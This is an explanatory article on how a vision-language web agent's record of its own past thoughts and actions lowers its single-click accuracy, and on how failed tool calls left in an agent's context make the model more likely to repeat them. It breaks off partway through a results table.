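# How a vision-language model's own past actions and reasoning distract it when it browses the web

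## How a vision-language model browses with its own history in view

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. That text can include commands, so a program can let the model operate a web browser. The program sends the model a screenshot, carries out the command it returns, then takes a new screenshot and repeats the process. A model that operates a graphical user interface (GUI) this way, by clicking, typing and scrolling, is called a GUI agent.

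A GUI agent usually gets a record of its earlier steps along with the current screenshot. The interaction trace is the part of that record the agent produced itself, namely the thoughts it wrote and the actions it took. The history is everything the program keeps from earlier steps: the trace, any old screenshots, and any text the browser or other tools returned.

An agent has trouble finishing long tasks without a record of its past actions and reasoning, called a trace, but the trace can also distract it from what is on the screen. In *Tuning Qwen2.5-VL to Improve Its Web Interaction Skills*, Yakovleva, Pärssinen and colleagues (2026) tested the open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B on web tasks that take a single click. The model succeeded about five percentage points less often with its trace in the input than without it. They attributed much of the drop to trace-driven bias, a tendency to act on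 what is stated or implied in the trace when the current screen shows otherwise.

### The loop and the written thought

OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes the basic loop in five steps. The developer's program sends the model a task, reads the actions in the model's reply, runs them in order, sends back an updated screenshot, and repeats until a reply contains no actions. Many agents also write a thought before each action.

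That addition goes back to ReAct (for "reason and act"), a prompting method from 2022. In *ReAct*, a post on Google's research blog, Yao and Cao (2022) explained that a model that only reasons in text has no contact with the outside world while it reasons, so it cannot update what it knows. To address this, the research paper, *ReAct* (2022), adds language to the agent's possible actions. If A is the set of actions the agent can take in its environment and L is the space of language, the agent now chooses from Â = A ∪ L. Writing a thought becomes another kind of action, but it does not move the cursor or load a page.

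A thought changes the model's input. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) restates the formalism, in which the context cₜ holds all actions and observations up to step t, and a thought âₜ turns it into cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ). The model then picks its next action based on that longer context. So a thought is useful only if the model reads it afterwards and is influenced by it, but this influence does damage when the thought is wrong or out of date.

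Yakovleva and colleagues built their agent on the ReAct pattern. Their test browser, VisionWebBrowser, accepts only two commands, mouse_move(x, y) and mouse_click(). At each step, it prompts the agent first for its reasoning and then for an action. Even an agent that never sees its earlier steps therefore sees the thought it has just written when it chooses an action.

### One sequence of tokens

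The model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or, for images, a numerical code for part of the picture. The context is the whole sequence available to the model when it produces its next token. For each new token, the model uses a calculation called attention, which assigns weights to the tokens already in the context and draws information from them in proportion to those weights.

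Training determines those weights, and no fixed rule ranks a new screenshot above a sentence the model wrote two steps ago. Chat formats label the model's own turns, but the labels are also tokens, and the model must learn how to interpret them. In that sense, the model processes its own earlier text like any other input, so the sentence "the cursor is on the link" can steer the next action whether a user or the model wrote it.

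The model also keeps no memory of the task between steps, so the surrounding program has to supply the record each time. In the sample code in *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's developer guide for its Claude models, the program adds each reply and the results of the actions to a list of messages, then sends the whole list back to the model.

To click on an element, the model must also turn a description of it into a position on the screen, which researchers call grounding. In *Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) define the task as producing a pair of pixel coordinates (x, y) from a screenshot and an instruction that describes an element. The answer is correct if the point falls inside the element's bounding box, the rectangle around it. Models often miss, especially on large and crowded screens. Zhao and colleagues suspect this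 is partly because, in ordinary training, the model learns from the correct coordinates but never sees where its own guess lands on the screenshot.

The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which continues the training of a finished model on examples of a particular kind of work. Unlike prompting, this changes the model's internal parameters. In *MolmoWeb*, Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open web agent on a mixture that included more than seven million grounding examples, each pairing a screenshot and a description with the point to click.

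### A first move that misses

One of the task descriptions that Yakovleva and colleagues give is "Switch the website's language to English." The target is a link with the word "English" on it. Suppose that the link sits near the top right corner, in a box that runs from 1180 to 1240 pixels across and from 20 to 40 pixels down. (The numbers, and the wording of the thoughts, are only for illustration.) The model's first guess at the position is slightly off. Here is what an agent that recovers from the miss has in its input at each step, in addition to the task itself:

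| Step | Current screenshot | Interaction trace | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cursor in the middle of the page | Empty | "The English link is at the top right. I move the cursor to the link." mouse_move(1165, 30) |
| 2 | Cursor 15 pixels to the left of the link | Thought and action from step 1 | "The cursor is beside the link, so I move it right." mouse_move(1210, 30) |
| 3 | Cursor on the link | Thoughts and actions from steps 1 and 2 | "The cursor is on the link. I click." mouse_click() |

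At step two, the screenshot and the trace in the model's input disagree about where the cursor is. The screenshot shows the cursor next to the link, while the trace contains the sentence "I move the cursor to the link", followed by a command that ran without an error. The browser put the cursor at exactly (1165, 30), as the command specified, but those coordinates were wrong. The text doesn't reveal the mistake because a command with the wrong coordinates can still run without an error. The mistake is visible only in the screenshot, where the cursor misses the link by fifteen pixels.

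An open-loop agent, one that does not check the result of an action before choosing the next, carries on with its plan. The trace records a move to the link and the plan has a click next, so the agent clicks on an empty part of the page. Yakovleva and colleagues found that their untrained model often combined several actions, such as a move, a click and some typing, in a single step, with no screenshot in between to check. In their benchmark the first click ends the task, so the open-loop agent takes no further steps. On a live website the page would stay in its old language, and the trace would now contain a second false statement, that the agent had clicked the English link.

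A closed-loop agent checks the screen first, then does what the table shows. For example, the agent of Zhao and colleagues judges at each step whether the cursor is over the target, and either moves it again or stops. In *Don't Act Blindly* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes down the change it expects from each action, then compares the next screenshot with that expectation. *Coati* (2026), a system for Android phones, uses a separate, lightweight model to make the comparison.

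A model that clicks at step two may have been misled by the trace, or it may have failed to see that the cursor was off the link. Zhao and colleagues tested this visual skill separately by asking models where a cursor was in relation to a box on a plain background, and even a strong base model struggled. Telling the two causes apart requires comparing runs with the trace to runs without it.

Small open models aren't the only ones that skip checks. Anthropic's guide to its models of late 2026 warns that Claude "sometimes acts as if its actions succeeded without explicitly checking their results", and offers developers a prompt telling it to take a screenshot and judge the outcome after each step. An agent prompt in *Lost in Recovery* (2026) similarly tells the model to consult a screenshot before moving the cursor and, if clicking a link loads nothing, to adjust the cursor's position until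 its tip falls on the element.

The guides also let agents check the screen less often than after every action, which saves time and money. Claude can return a click, some typing and a screenshot as one batch, and OpenAI suggests checking the screen "after a short group of actions". The agent still sees the result, but only after the batch has run, so if the first click misses, it types into whatever has keyboard focus. The text result may not reveal the miss, because Anthropic's guide accepts a bare "OK" for most actions, which confirms only that the command ran.

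### When the screenshot has no cursor

Many screenshots do not show a cursor, although the example assumed one. *Cradle* (2024), a framework for computer control, has to redraw the mouse pointer in magenta because it is "not present in captured screenshots". Playwright, the browser-control software behind both VisionWebBrowser and some of OpenAI's sample agents, also leaves the cursor out of its screenshots. A developer's note, *playwright mouse cursor*, gives code for drawing a substitute on the page before the screenshot is taken.

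Yakovleva and colleagues draw a macOS-style arrow into every screenshot and say this is what sets their environment apart from existing ones. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) instead marks a mouse move with a blue circle and supplies a close-up of the area. It also instructs the model that compares the before and after screens to never assume success without clear evidence.

If the screenshots don't show the cursor and the link doesn't light up when the mouse passes over it, the second screenshot in step two of the example is identical to the first, whether or not the cursor reached the link. The agent therefore can't detect the miss from the picture. Its only evidence of the cursor's position is the number 1165 in the trace, which it can recognize as a miss only if it already knows where the link begins. Some toolsets, including Anthropic's, have a command that reports the cursor's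 coordinates as text, but the agent would still need to know where the link begins.

Many agents click at a coordinate in one action, without the intermediate state. If the click misses, the only sign, if there is one, is that the page doesn't change.

### What agents keep from earlier steps

An agent doesn't need any history to make a single click, but it does for longer tasks, because the screen often does not show how the agent got there. *SecAgent* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a search, where the right result to click depends on the earlier query and on the pages and links the agent has already visited. With only the instruction and the current screenshot, an agent might open the same useless result repeatedly.

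When its trace is visible, the agent of Yakovleva and colleagues receives the fullest text record, which keeps every thought and action. Other designs drop the thoughts. MolmoWeb, the agent of Gupta and colleagues, receives its last ten actions and the address and title of the current page. Such a list is short, but Xie and colleagues object that click coordinates mean little without the screenshots they refer to. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) add in *PAL-UI* that agents with an action list typically have no check on whether each action worked, which leaves them prone to repeating failures. In the language-link example, an actions-only record at step two would contain only mouse_move(1165, 30), so it would include no false statement about the link, but also no mention of it.

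Summaries are a middle way. Xie and colleagues' agent rewrites a short account of the task so far at every step, and receives it at the next step with the previous screenshot and action. Liu and colleagues have a VLM caption each screenshot and, separately, compare the screens before and after each action to note whether the action had the intended effect. Their agent can also retrieve an old screenshot by its step number. A before-and-after comparison could catch the missed move if the cursor is visible and the model interprets the screenshots correctly. If the model misinterprets them, the error goes into the summary and stays there.

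Keeping the screenshots themselves would avoid some of this, but a screenshot sent to Claude takes roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, while an action takes only a handful. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026), a 200,000-token context can fill up in well under 100 screenshots. Anthropic suggested keeping the latest three by default and clearing older ones in batches of 25, replacing each with "[Image omitted]". It recommended adding a written summary for tasks of more than about fifty actions.

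This kind of clearing removes screenshots but keeps what the agent wrote about them. Thirty steps after the missed move, the claim about the link would still be in the context, but the screenshot that contradicted it would be gone. Anthropic now advises against clearing screenshots this way on its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, because removing a screenshot invalidates every later block of the model's thinking in the record, and that thinking is lost too.

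## The single-click experiment with the history hidden and shown

Yakovleva and colleagues chose tasks in which the history is of no use. Each task ends with the first click, and the instruction and current screen contain everything the agent needs for that click. An agent without the history could therefore do as well as one with it. If the agent with the history does worse, the history is probably the reason. The researchers tested its effect because agents need a history for longer tasks.

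### The benchmark

The benchmark has 430 tasks, each on a web page saved as a file, so the page stays the same between runs. For every task the researchers stored the target's bounding box and its XPath, an address that identifies one element in the page's code. Cookie banners and pop-ups can still appear when the browser opens a saved page, and they sometimes cover the target or shift the layout. The software uses the stored box and XPath to detect this and drops the affected tasks from the score.

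Each task comes in two wordings. The simplified wording follows the template "Click on the element that displays {text} or conveys its meaning". The human-like wording is a request, such as switching the website's language to English, that leaves the agent to work out what to click. Qwen2.5-VL-32B wrote these requests itself, so they may suit the model better than a real user's would. Success rates for the two wordings stayed within one or two points of each other throughout the paper.

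The agent can move the cursor several times before clicking, within a step limit. A click succeeds if the cursor is inside the target's bounding box. Yakovleva and colleagues ran every task five times and averaged the results, for at most 2,150 runs per combination of setting and wording.

### Results for the untrained model

The table gives the share of runs in which the model clicked the right element before the researchers trained it. Behavioral guidance is a set of prompt instructions to check the cursor against the target and take one action at a time.

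| Interaction trace | Behavioral guidance | Simplified wording | Human-like wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Present | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Shown | Present | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Shown | Absent | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The first two rows differ only in whether the trace is shown. Showing it lowered the success rate by five percentage points with the simplified wording and four with the human-like wording, or roughly 110 and 85 extra failures in 2,150 runs.

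The reported 95% confidence intervals extend one point either way, or two for the 0.86. Intervals of about this size result from treating all 2,150 runs as independent. The runs aren't quite independent, because the five runs of a task share a page and a target, and a model that misses a tiny link once will probably miss it again. In the extreme case, where all five runs of a task always came out the same, there would be only 430 independent results, and the interval around 0.87 would extend about three points either way. The evidence for the drop would then be weaker, though it helps that both settings use the same tasks. The drop is probably real, but its size is less certain than the reported intervals suggest.

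When Yakovleva and colleagues introduce their training results, they give the untrained model's success rate with the trace hidden as 0.86–0.87, but the table has 0.92 and 0.91. The table is almost certainly right, because in the next sentence they describe a drop of about five points when the trace is visible, which makes sense only from the higher starting point.

Yakovleva and colleagues did not report a run with both the trace and the guidance removed, so the table doesn't show how much of the 0.91–0.92 depends on the guidance. Comparing the top row with the bottom one overstates the effect of the trace alone, because both the trace and the guidance change between them.

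### An instruction to check the cursor

The guidance goes into the prompt that asks for a thought. It tells the agent to take three steps:

1. Describe the location of the target element.
2. Locate the cursor and determine whether it is currently pointing at the target.
3. Decide on the next action from their relative positions.

It also describes the cursor, a black arrow with a thin white outline, so that the model can recognize it. It tells the agent not to move and click in a single step.

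This is the right advice for step two of the language-link example, but it had almost no effect in the experiment. With the trace visible, adding the guidance left the simplified score at 0.87 and raised the human-like score from 0.86 to 0.87. Yakovleva and colleagues call this a marginal improvement of 1%, but it is within the reported uncertainty.

One possible reason is that the trace already contains an answer to the question in the guidance. When asked whether the cursor is on the link, the model can answer from the screenshot or from its own earlier sentence about moving the cursor there. The model is prompted to use the screenshot, but the prompt can't ensure that it does, and either source produces a fluent thought that appears to follow the instructions.

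The model may also be bad at what the guidance asks for. *Training AI Agents to Navigate Web Interfaces through Visual Input* (Pärssinen, 2025), a master's thesis by one of the paper's coauthors, tested the same model on finding the cursor and naming the element under it. The untrained model scored 0.49. It often failed to find a cursor in plain view and often described one when the picture had none. Its true score is probably somewhat higher, because another copy of the model graded the answers and Pärssinen found that it had marked correct ones as wrong. Still, telling the model to locate the cursor can't help much when it frequently can't find it.

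But that weakness alone does not explain the drop. The agent scored four or five points higher when its trace was hidden, even though its guidance and visual ability were the same.

### Where the extra failures arise

Yakovleva and colleagues did not break the loss down by step, but we can infer a breakdown from the other numbers they published.

The trace is empty at step one, so the agent has the same input whether the trace is hidden or shown. Its first mouse move should therefore miss equally often in both settings, apart from chance. Any systematic difference has to arise from step two on, when the trace contains what the agent has already written.

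What happens after a miss is the subject of another measurement in the paper, the closed-loop correction rate. It is the share of inaccurate first mouse moves that the agent later corrects and turns into a successful click:

R = (runs with a missed first move that end in success) / (all runs with a missed first move)

The untrained model recovered from 1.9% of its misses (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 4.3%), even though the guidance in the prompt told it to check whether the cursor was on the target. Yakovleva and colleagues measured this rate with the human-like wording and the trace visible. They found that the model rarely revised a move in these runs and usually went straight to the click.

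The paper does not give the number of missed first moves, but it can be estimated from the width of the interval, which narrows as the number of cases grows. Five corrections in about 260 misses, or six in about 310, come closest to the published figures. If the rate were a share of all 2,150 runs, the interval would be much narrower, from about 1.4% to 2.6%. A success rate of 0.87 in the same setting means about 280 failures, which is close to the estimated number of misses. This suggests that nearly every failure was a first move that missed, followed by a click in the wrong place.

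A little algebra then gives the recovery rate with the trace hidden. Let m be the share of runs in which the first move misses, and r the share of those misses from which the agent recovers. If every accurate first move leads to a successful click, the success rate s is

s = (1 − m) + r·m

With the trace shown, s is 0.87 and r is 0.019, so m comes to about 0.133. With the trace hidden, m should be the same and s is 0.91, so r has to be about 0.32. In rounded numbers of runs, and assuming that the software excluded no tasks:

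| | Trace shown | Trace hidden |
|---|---|---|
| First move on the target | 1,865 | 1,865 |
| First move off the target | 285 | 285 |
| Misses later corrected | 5 | 92 |
| Successful runs | 1,870 | 1,957 |

On this reading, the agent recovers from about a third of its misses when it can't see its trace and from almost none when it can. The average success rate understates this change because in most runs the agent has nothing to correct.

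The estimate of a third is rough. It ranges from 18% to 44% when the two success rates are moved to opposite ends of their one-point intervals. It also depends on the assumption that the agent doesn't move a well-placed cursor off the target. If the trace sometimes caused the agent to do this, that would account for some of the lost clicks. The close match between misses and failures suggests this was rare, but the numbers are too imprecise to rule it out. Measuring the correction rate directly with the trace hidden would settle the question, but the paper does not include that measurement.

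Even on this estimate, the trace accounts for fewer than a third of the 280 failures, and about 190 would remain without it. In some of those, the model probably judged a cursor just beside the target to be on it, or moved the cursor again and missed again.

### Evidence from a test with a stated earlier move

A test in Pärssinen's thesis, called "golf", shows the second step more directly. The model sees one screenshot and has to choose between moving the cursor and clicking. To imitate the middle of a task, the prompt says that an earlier move brought the cursor to its present position. The cursor's distance from the target varies at random, with a spread of about twice the target's width and height. Only about 4% of cursors land inside the target's box, so another move is nearly always correct.

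The untrained model got 79% of these cases right, and Yakovleva and colleagues report the same figure. It often clicked when it should have moved. Pärssinen's explanation is that the model reads about the earlier move, treats it as correct, and clicks without checking the image.

Pärssinen found no clear relation between the cursor's distance from the target and the model's correctness. If the model had inspected the image and misjudged near misses, its errors should have clustered where the cursor was close to the target. The result favors the explanation that the model relied on the text, though the thesis plots the relation only for a fine-tuned version of the model. The test also never omits the sentence about the earlier move, so it can't show how many of the wrong clicks that sentence caused.

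The thesis then describes the same habit in an actual browser. In an earlier benchmark of 178 single-click tasks, the agent could see its full history, including old screenshots, and could scroll, type and zoom as well as move and click. It could call the model at most 20 times per task, enough for ten pairs of thought and action. The untrained model succeeded in 83% of tasks. When its first move missed, it rarely compared the cursor's position with the image before clicking. Pärssinen did not run these tasks with the history hidden, so they don't show what caused the habit. The lower score isn't evidence of a stronger effect either, because the wider choice of commands also hurt performance. In some runs, the agent scrolled until its calls ran out.

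### Why a second look might help

In the reconstruction, the agent with its trace hidden corrects a third of its misses, but it may not have recognized them as misses. At step two, as at step one, it receives a page, a cursor somewhere on it and a request to click something, with no sign that it has already tried. It may just aim again, and the second attempt will sometimes hit. If this explanation is right, the trace does harm by leading the agent to treat the aiming as finished.

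The agent still has to recognize when the cursor has arrived, or it would keep moving until it ran out of steps. Its success rate of 0.91–0.92 implies that it usually does, at least with the guidance in the prompt.

A second look doesn't help every model. Zhao and colleagues tried the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ScreenSpot-v2, a standard test of grounding, without training it for the task. The model was right 88.8% of the time when it named the target's coordinates in one step. Its accuracy fell to 36.3% when it could move a drawn cursor over up to ten steps, with its earlier moves in the input, and to 1.3% when it was told to give each move as an offset from the current position. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was much less accurate in one step, improved from 17.5% to 21.7% when it moved the cursor using coordinates and to 25.5% using offsets.

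The 7B model's collapse looks like a far more severe version of what Yakovleva and colleagues found, but Zhao and colleagues did not repeat the test with the history removed. Their other results suggest that poor vision was part of the cause. In their cursor-and-box test, which had no history, the 7B model did well only when the box was near the center of the image and failed toward the edges. A model that can't tell whether its cursor is on the target gains little from checking, and may move away from a correct position. The 32B model in the single-click experiment evidently sees well enough to gain from another look, and the trace can suppress that gain.

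The experiment provides less evidence on whether a trace also worsens aim. The agent always makes its first move with an empty trace, and when the trace is visible, it rarely makes a second. In a longer task, the agent has to aim at each new element with a record of everything before it. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) found that giving GUI agents a memory of full screenshots reduced misunderstandings of the state of the screen from 73.1% to 69.6%, but raised grounding errors from 27.5% to 36.1%. The paper suggests that this is because the detail relevant to the action is small and easily lost in a full screenshot. A false sentence in a text trace works by a different mechanism, but the single-click result still should not be taken to show that history leaves aim intact.

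### What the drop could mean over ten clicks

Five points may seem minor for a single click. Suppose, though, that a task takes ten clicks, that each one succeeds or fails independently of the others, and that a single miss ruins the task. The chance of finishing is then the success rate raised to the tenth power:

- Trace hidden: 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.43
- Trace shown: 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.25

With the human-like wording, where the hidden-trace rate is 0.91, the comparison is 0.39 against 0.25.

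None of these assumptions holds in real tasks. A click on an empty part of a page usually changes nothing, and an agent that notices can try again. The benchmark allows only one click, so it treats many errors as final that an agent could correct on a live site. The agent might not correct them, though, since it rarely corrected a move when its trace was shown.

Errors also cluster on dense pages. In Pärssinen's benchmark, the untrained model succeeded on 92% of tasks on sparse pages and 73% on dense ones. At the overall rate of 83%, ten clicks in a row would all succeed about 16% of the time. But if half of all ten-click tasks stayed on sparse pages and half on dense ones, the success rates would be 43% and 4%, for an average of about 24%. Raising the average rate to the tenth power therefore underestimates success when some tasks are consistently easy.

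Other differences could make the drop larger. In the single-click tasks, the trace is usually very short when it matters, perhaps one thought and one move. After nine clicks it would be much longer, and the experiment doesn't show whether the effect grows with the trace's length.

Hiding the trace also removes nothing the agent needs in this benchmark, but it would in a longer task. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn from Move*, built short tasks in which the agent has to learn from its own earlier moves. In one, it drags a shape into a matching outline, but the shape travels farther or less far than the movement command specifies, by a factor that changes from one episode to the next. The current screenshot shows where the shape is, but to work out the factor, the agent has to compare the distance it commanded with the distance the shape moved, which requires the record of its action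 and the previous screen. Without that history, it could only keep guessing. The single-click benchmark excludes such tasks by design, and Lu and colleagues did not test an agent with its history hidden.

### What the comparison leaves open

The result comes from one model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which Alibaba's Qwen team released on March 24, 2025 (Willison, 2025). It was about a year old when the paper appeared and is well behind the models of late 2026. Pärssinen says the developers of its successor, Qwen3-VL, claimed to have reduced the tendency to favor text over images. There appears to be no replication of the hidden-versus-shown comparison on that model or any other, and no later version of the paper. Anthropic's warning that its current models sometimes skip checks suggests that the behavior persists in newer models, but it doesn't show that the trace causes it.

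Later work also separates moving the cursor from clicking. Lu and colleagues give the agent a new screenshot after each cursor movement, mouse button press and button release. A 9-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 50.0% of their tasks, against 19.6% for a version that had to click or drag in a single action. This supports the idea that seeing the screen between actions helps a model trained to use it, but the comparison doesn't test how the written trace affects performance.

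Yakovleva and colleagues also showed or hid the trace's thoughts and actions together. If the thoughts cause the harm, as they would in the language-link example, a record of only the actions could avoid it. But that might not be enough, because in the golf test the prompt mentioned only an earlier move and the model still clicked too readily.

A result from desktop tasks suggests that stated intentions may be part of the problem. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that checks each action by first describing what changed on the screen. The model normally writes this description from the grounded action, which is tied to a specific place on the screen. When it received the intended action instead, accuracy fell by 1.38%. The suggested reason is that the model then looks for the intended outcome and pays less attention to what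 happened. The effect is small and concerns a separate checking stage, but the single-click experiment lacks a similar change to the input.

A visible trace adds claims to the input and also makes it longer. Extra text of any kind might draw the model's attention away from the screenshot, even if it didn't mention the cursor or the link. The very low correction rate and the tendency to click straight after moving fit better with a model that treats its move as successful. But Yakovleva and colleagues did not test neutral text of the same length, so they could not separate the effect of the trace's content from the effect of its presence.

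## Which part of a failed attempt's record does the harm

Yakovleva and colleagues showed or hid the whole trace, so the drop in their click task could come from the trace's wording, its length, or the fact that the model wrote it. Two experiments from 2026 vary these separately. Their agents work only with text, calling tools and searching documents, so the results bear indirectly on the click task. But with text, an experimenter can change one sentence of a record and leave everything else identical.

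### What happens after a tool call fails

A tool call is a line of text, such as `find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann')`, that the surrounding program runs as a function call. When a call fails, the program usually adds the call and the error message to the context and asks the model to continue. Developers expect the error message to steer the model away from the failed call. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured whether it does.

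Gumaan built a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, calendars and messages. Each test item stops a task at one decision point and includes the instructions, the goal, the steps that have succeeded so far and one wrong call. Gumaan made the wrong calls by altering correct ones according to fixed rules. One rule renames an argument, changing `name` to `contact_name`. Another writes out a date in words where the tool expects digits. Gumaan did not use the models' own mistakes because stronger models make rarer and harder ones, so each model would have faced a different test.

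For each item, Gumaan compared the probability that the model writes the wrong call before the attempt with the probability after the program has recorded the failure. The difference is the corrective gain. If C is the context before the attempt,

G = log P(call | C) − log P(call | C + call + error message)

A positive gain means the record made the failed call less likely, as developers intend, and a negative gain means it made the call more likely.

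The gain was negative for all six models, which had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. It averaged −17.38 nats (units of natural logarithm), which corresponds to the failed call becoming about 35 million times as probable as before. That figure is a poor guide to how the agent will act, because any exact string of many tokens has a tiny probability to begin with. The log-probability rose by about 1.03 nats per token of the call, or a factor of 2.8 in probability.

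Two other measures are easier to interpret. Gumaan took four candidate calls for each item (the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones) and scaled their probabilities to add up to one. The failed call's share rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Gumaan also tested greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The model never wrote the failed call before the attempt, but wrote it token for token on 19% of items afterwards.

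The three SmolLM2 models account for almost all of the 19%. They repeated the failed call on 43%, 41% and 27% of items, while Qwen2.5-0.5B repeated it on 3% and the other two models never did. The failed call also became more probable for those two models, but it was never their most probable output.

### Separating the call from the error message

The record of a failure puts the text of the call into the context, and it also tells the model that the call failed. To separate these, Gumaan used a neutral observation. The program acknowledges the call with a reply such as "Call recorded", which gives no indication of success or failure. Comparing this context with the one before the attempt gives the effect of having the call in the context at all, the copying term:

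copying = log P(call | C + call + neutral reply) − log P(call | C)

Replacing the neutral reply with the real error message then gives the effect of learning that the call failed, the meaning term:

meaning = log P(call | C + call + error message) − log P(call | C + call + neutral reply)

When the two are added, the probability under the neutral reply cancels out and leaves −G. If the models simply didn't understand error messages, the meaning term would be near zero. If they understood them and acted on them, it would be strongly negative. The averages, in nats, were:

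| Model | Corrective gain | Copying term | Meaning term | Failed call's share, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −23.92 | 21.69 | 2.23 | 0.14, 0.88 |
| SmolLM2-360M | −18.62 | 16.08 | 2.54 | 0.12, 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −13.91 | 9.91 | 4.00 | 0.01, 0.60 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −21.50 | 18.25 | 2.78 | 0.01, 0.30 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −12.41 | 9.42 | 3.26 | 0.01, 0.25 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −13.91 | 11.67 | 2.24 | 0.05, 0.48 |

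(For Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B the two terms miss the total by up to half a nat, probably because the averages cover slightly different sets of items.)

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the call's log-probability rose by 9.91 when the context held only the call and a neutral reply. The error message raised it by another 4.00, when it should have lowered it. Gumaan suggests that an explanation of the error has to name the tool and the argument again, which puts more of the call's text into the context. Across the six models, the copying term averages 14.50 of the 17.38 nats, or 83%.

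The error message helped slightly in a second test, where three of the models had to repair short Python programs and the observation was the Python interpreter's output. The meaning term was negative, so the error output pushed the models away from the faulty program, but far too weakly to offset the copying. For SmolLM2-360M, the meaning term subtracted 0.67 nats, while the copying term added 71.02. These figures are for whole programs, which are much longer than tool calls. Per token, the total effect was about the same as in the office.

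The neutral reply, "Call recorded", might sound mildly encouraging, so Gumaan also tried a false report that the call had succeeded. In five of the six models, replacing the error message with this success report changed the log-probability of repeating the call by less than one nat. To test whether length mattered, Gumaan padded the neutral reply to the length of the error message. The error message's extra length does not explain the copying term, which averaged 16.64 nats with the padding and 14.50 without it.

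Copying also makes the correct call more likely, since it often differs from the failed one by a single argument. The correct call's log-probability rose by 4.30 nats on average, but the failed call's rose much more, and the gap between the two moved 13.12 nats in favor of the failed call.

### Why text in the context attracts copies of itself

Induction heads are a known mechanism for this kind of copying in language models. They develop during training from some of the model's attention heads, the units that carry out the attention calculation. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that an induction head searches the context for earlier tokens that match the current one, which lets the model continue the sequence as it went before. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) gives the example input "a b c d e c d e c d e". At the last "e", the head finds the earlier "e" and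 the "c" that followed it, so the model predicts "c".

Copying sequences from earlier in the context is useful most of the time. It lets a model reuse a name from earlier in a document or follow a format from a few examples. But once the model has repeated the first few tokens of a failed call, the same mechanism makes the rest of the call more likely.

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how repetition in a model's context makes further repetition more likely. They repeated a sentence many times in the context of a 750-million-parameter model and tracked the probability of the sentence's words. For instance, "oranges" is more probable after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone. A single earlier occurrence raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens. Further repetitions almost always raised it more, until it leveled off. This happened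 even with strings of random words, but the probability climbed faster for sentences to which the model already gave a high probability. This is a problem for agents, because the calls they make are by definition ones to which they gave a high probability.

Gumaan saw the same reinforcement with failed calls, even though an error message followed each one. In the two models used for this test, a second failure of the same call raised its log-probability by 3.33 nats over a single failure, and three failures raised it by 4.03. The position of the failure in the record mattered little. Moving it before the successful steps, so that it was no longer the latest entry, lowered the log-probability by only 0.88 nats.

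Gumaan inferred the link to induction heads from the models' behavior, without examining their internals. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a second, cruder mechanism for repetition that appears early in training, in which attention collapses onto uninformative tokens such as line breaks. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes a rival explanation that attributes repetition to repetitive training text, though this overlaps with the induction-head explanation because repetitive training data affects whether induction heads form.

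The more pressing doubt is that Gumaan's largest model is tiny by 2026 standards. In SmolLM2, the only family with more than one model in the test, the copying term shrank from 21.69 to 11.67 nats as the models grew, while the meaning term hardly changed. A line fitted to all six models reaches a gain of zero at about 38 billion parameters. Leaving out one model at a time moves that point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan advises against relying on it. The click experiment's model has 32 billion parameters, which is within that range, so the line can't be used to predict whether it would show a gain.

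Much larger models also repeat calls. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that Gemini-3-Flash, when it chose one tool call at a time, repeated an identical call in 30–45% of tasks on two question-answering benchmarks, often right after a failure or an empty result. Without a neutral-reply control, this doesn't show that copying caused the repetition.

### Remedies that change the record

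If the harm comes from the text of the call, a clearer error message shouldn't reduce it, and Gumaan found no significant reduction. Cutting the message down to the name of the error changed the log-probability of a repeat by −0.28 nats. Expanding it with the tool's correct format and a hint changed it by −0.20. Both 95% confidence intervals include zero. Adding the instruction "Do not repeat a call that has already failed" to the prompt changed it by +0.07, also indistinguishable from zero.

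Replacing the failed call with a description worked much better. The program has the error type, so it can write a line such as "attempt 1 failed: create_event, an argument was badly formatted". This removed 76% of the effect across the six models. The failed call remained about four nats more likely than before the attempt, but greedy decoding almost never reproduced it. In the two models where Gumaan compared them, a bare "attempt 1 failed" reduced repetition slightly more than the full description did, so the diagnosis wasn't responsible for the improvement.

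The program can also leave the record unchanged and block a repeated call while the model is writing it. Gumaan's ban acts at the decoder, the part of the software that chooses each token from the model's probabilities. When the model has written every token of a failed call except the last, the decoder sets the probability of that last token to zero. Blocking the first token instead would also rule out the corrected call, which usually begins the same way.

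Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work through 24 office tasks on its own, with up to six steps each and greedy decoding:

| What the program does after a failure | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failure | Runs that end in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and error message | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Also says "do not repeat" | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Replaces the call with a description | 16% | 8% | 33% |
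| Deletes the failed attempt | 80% | 67% | 33% |
| Keeps the call, bans it at the decoder | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Uses the description and the ban | 7% | 4% | 33% |

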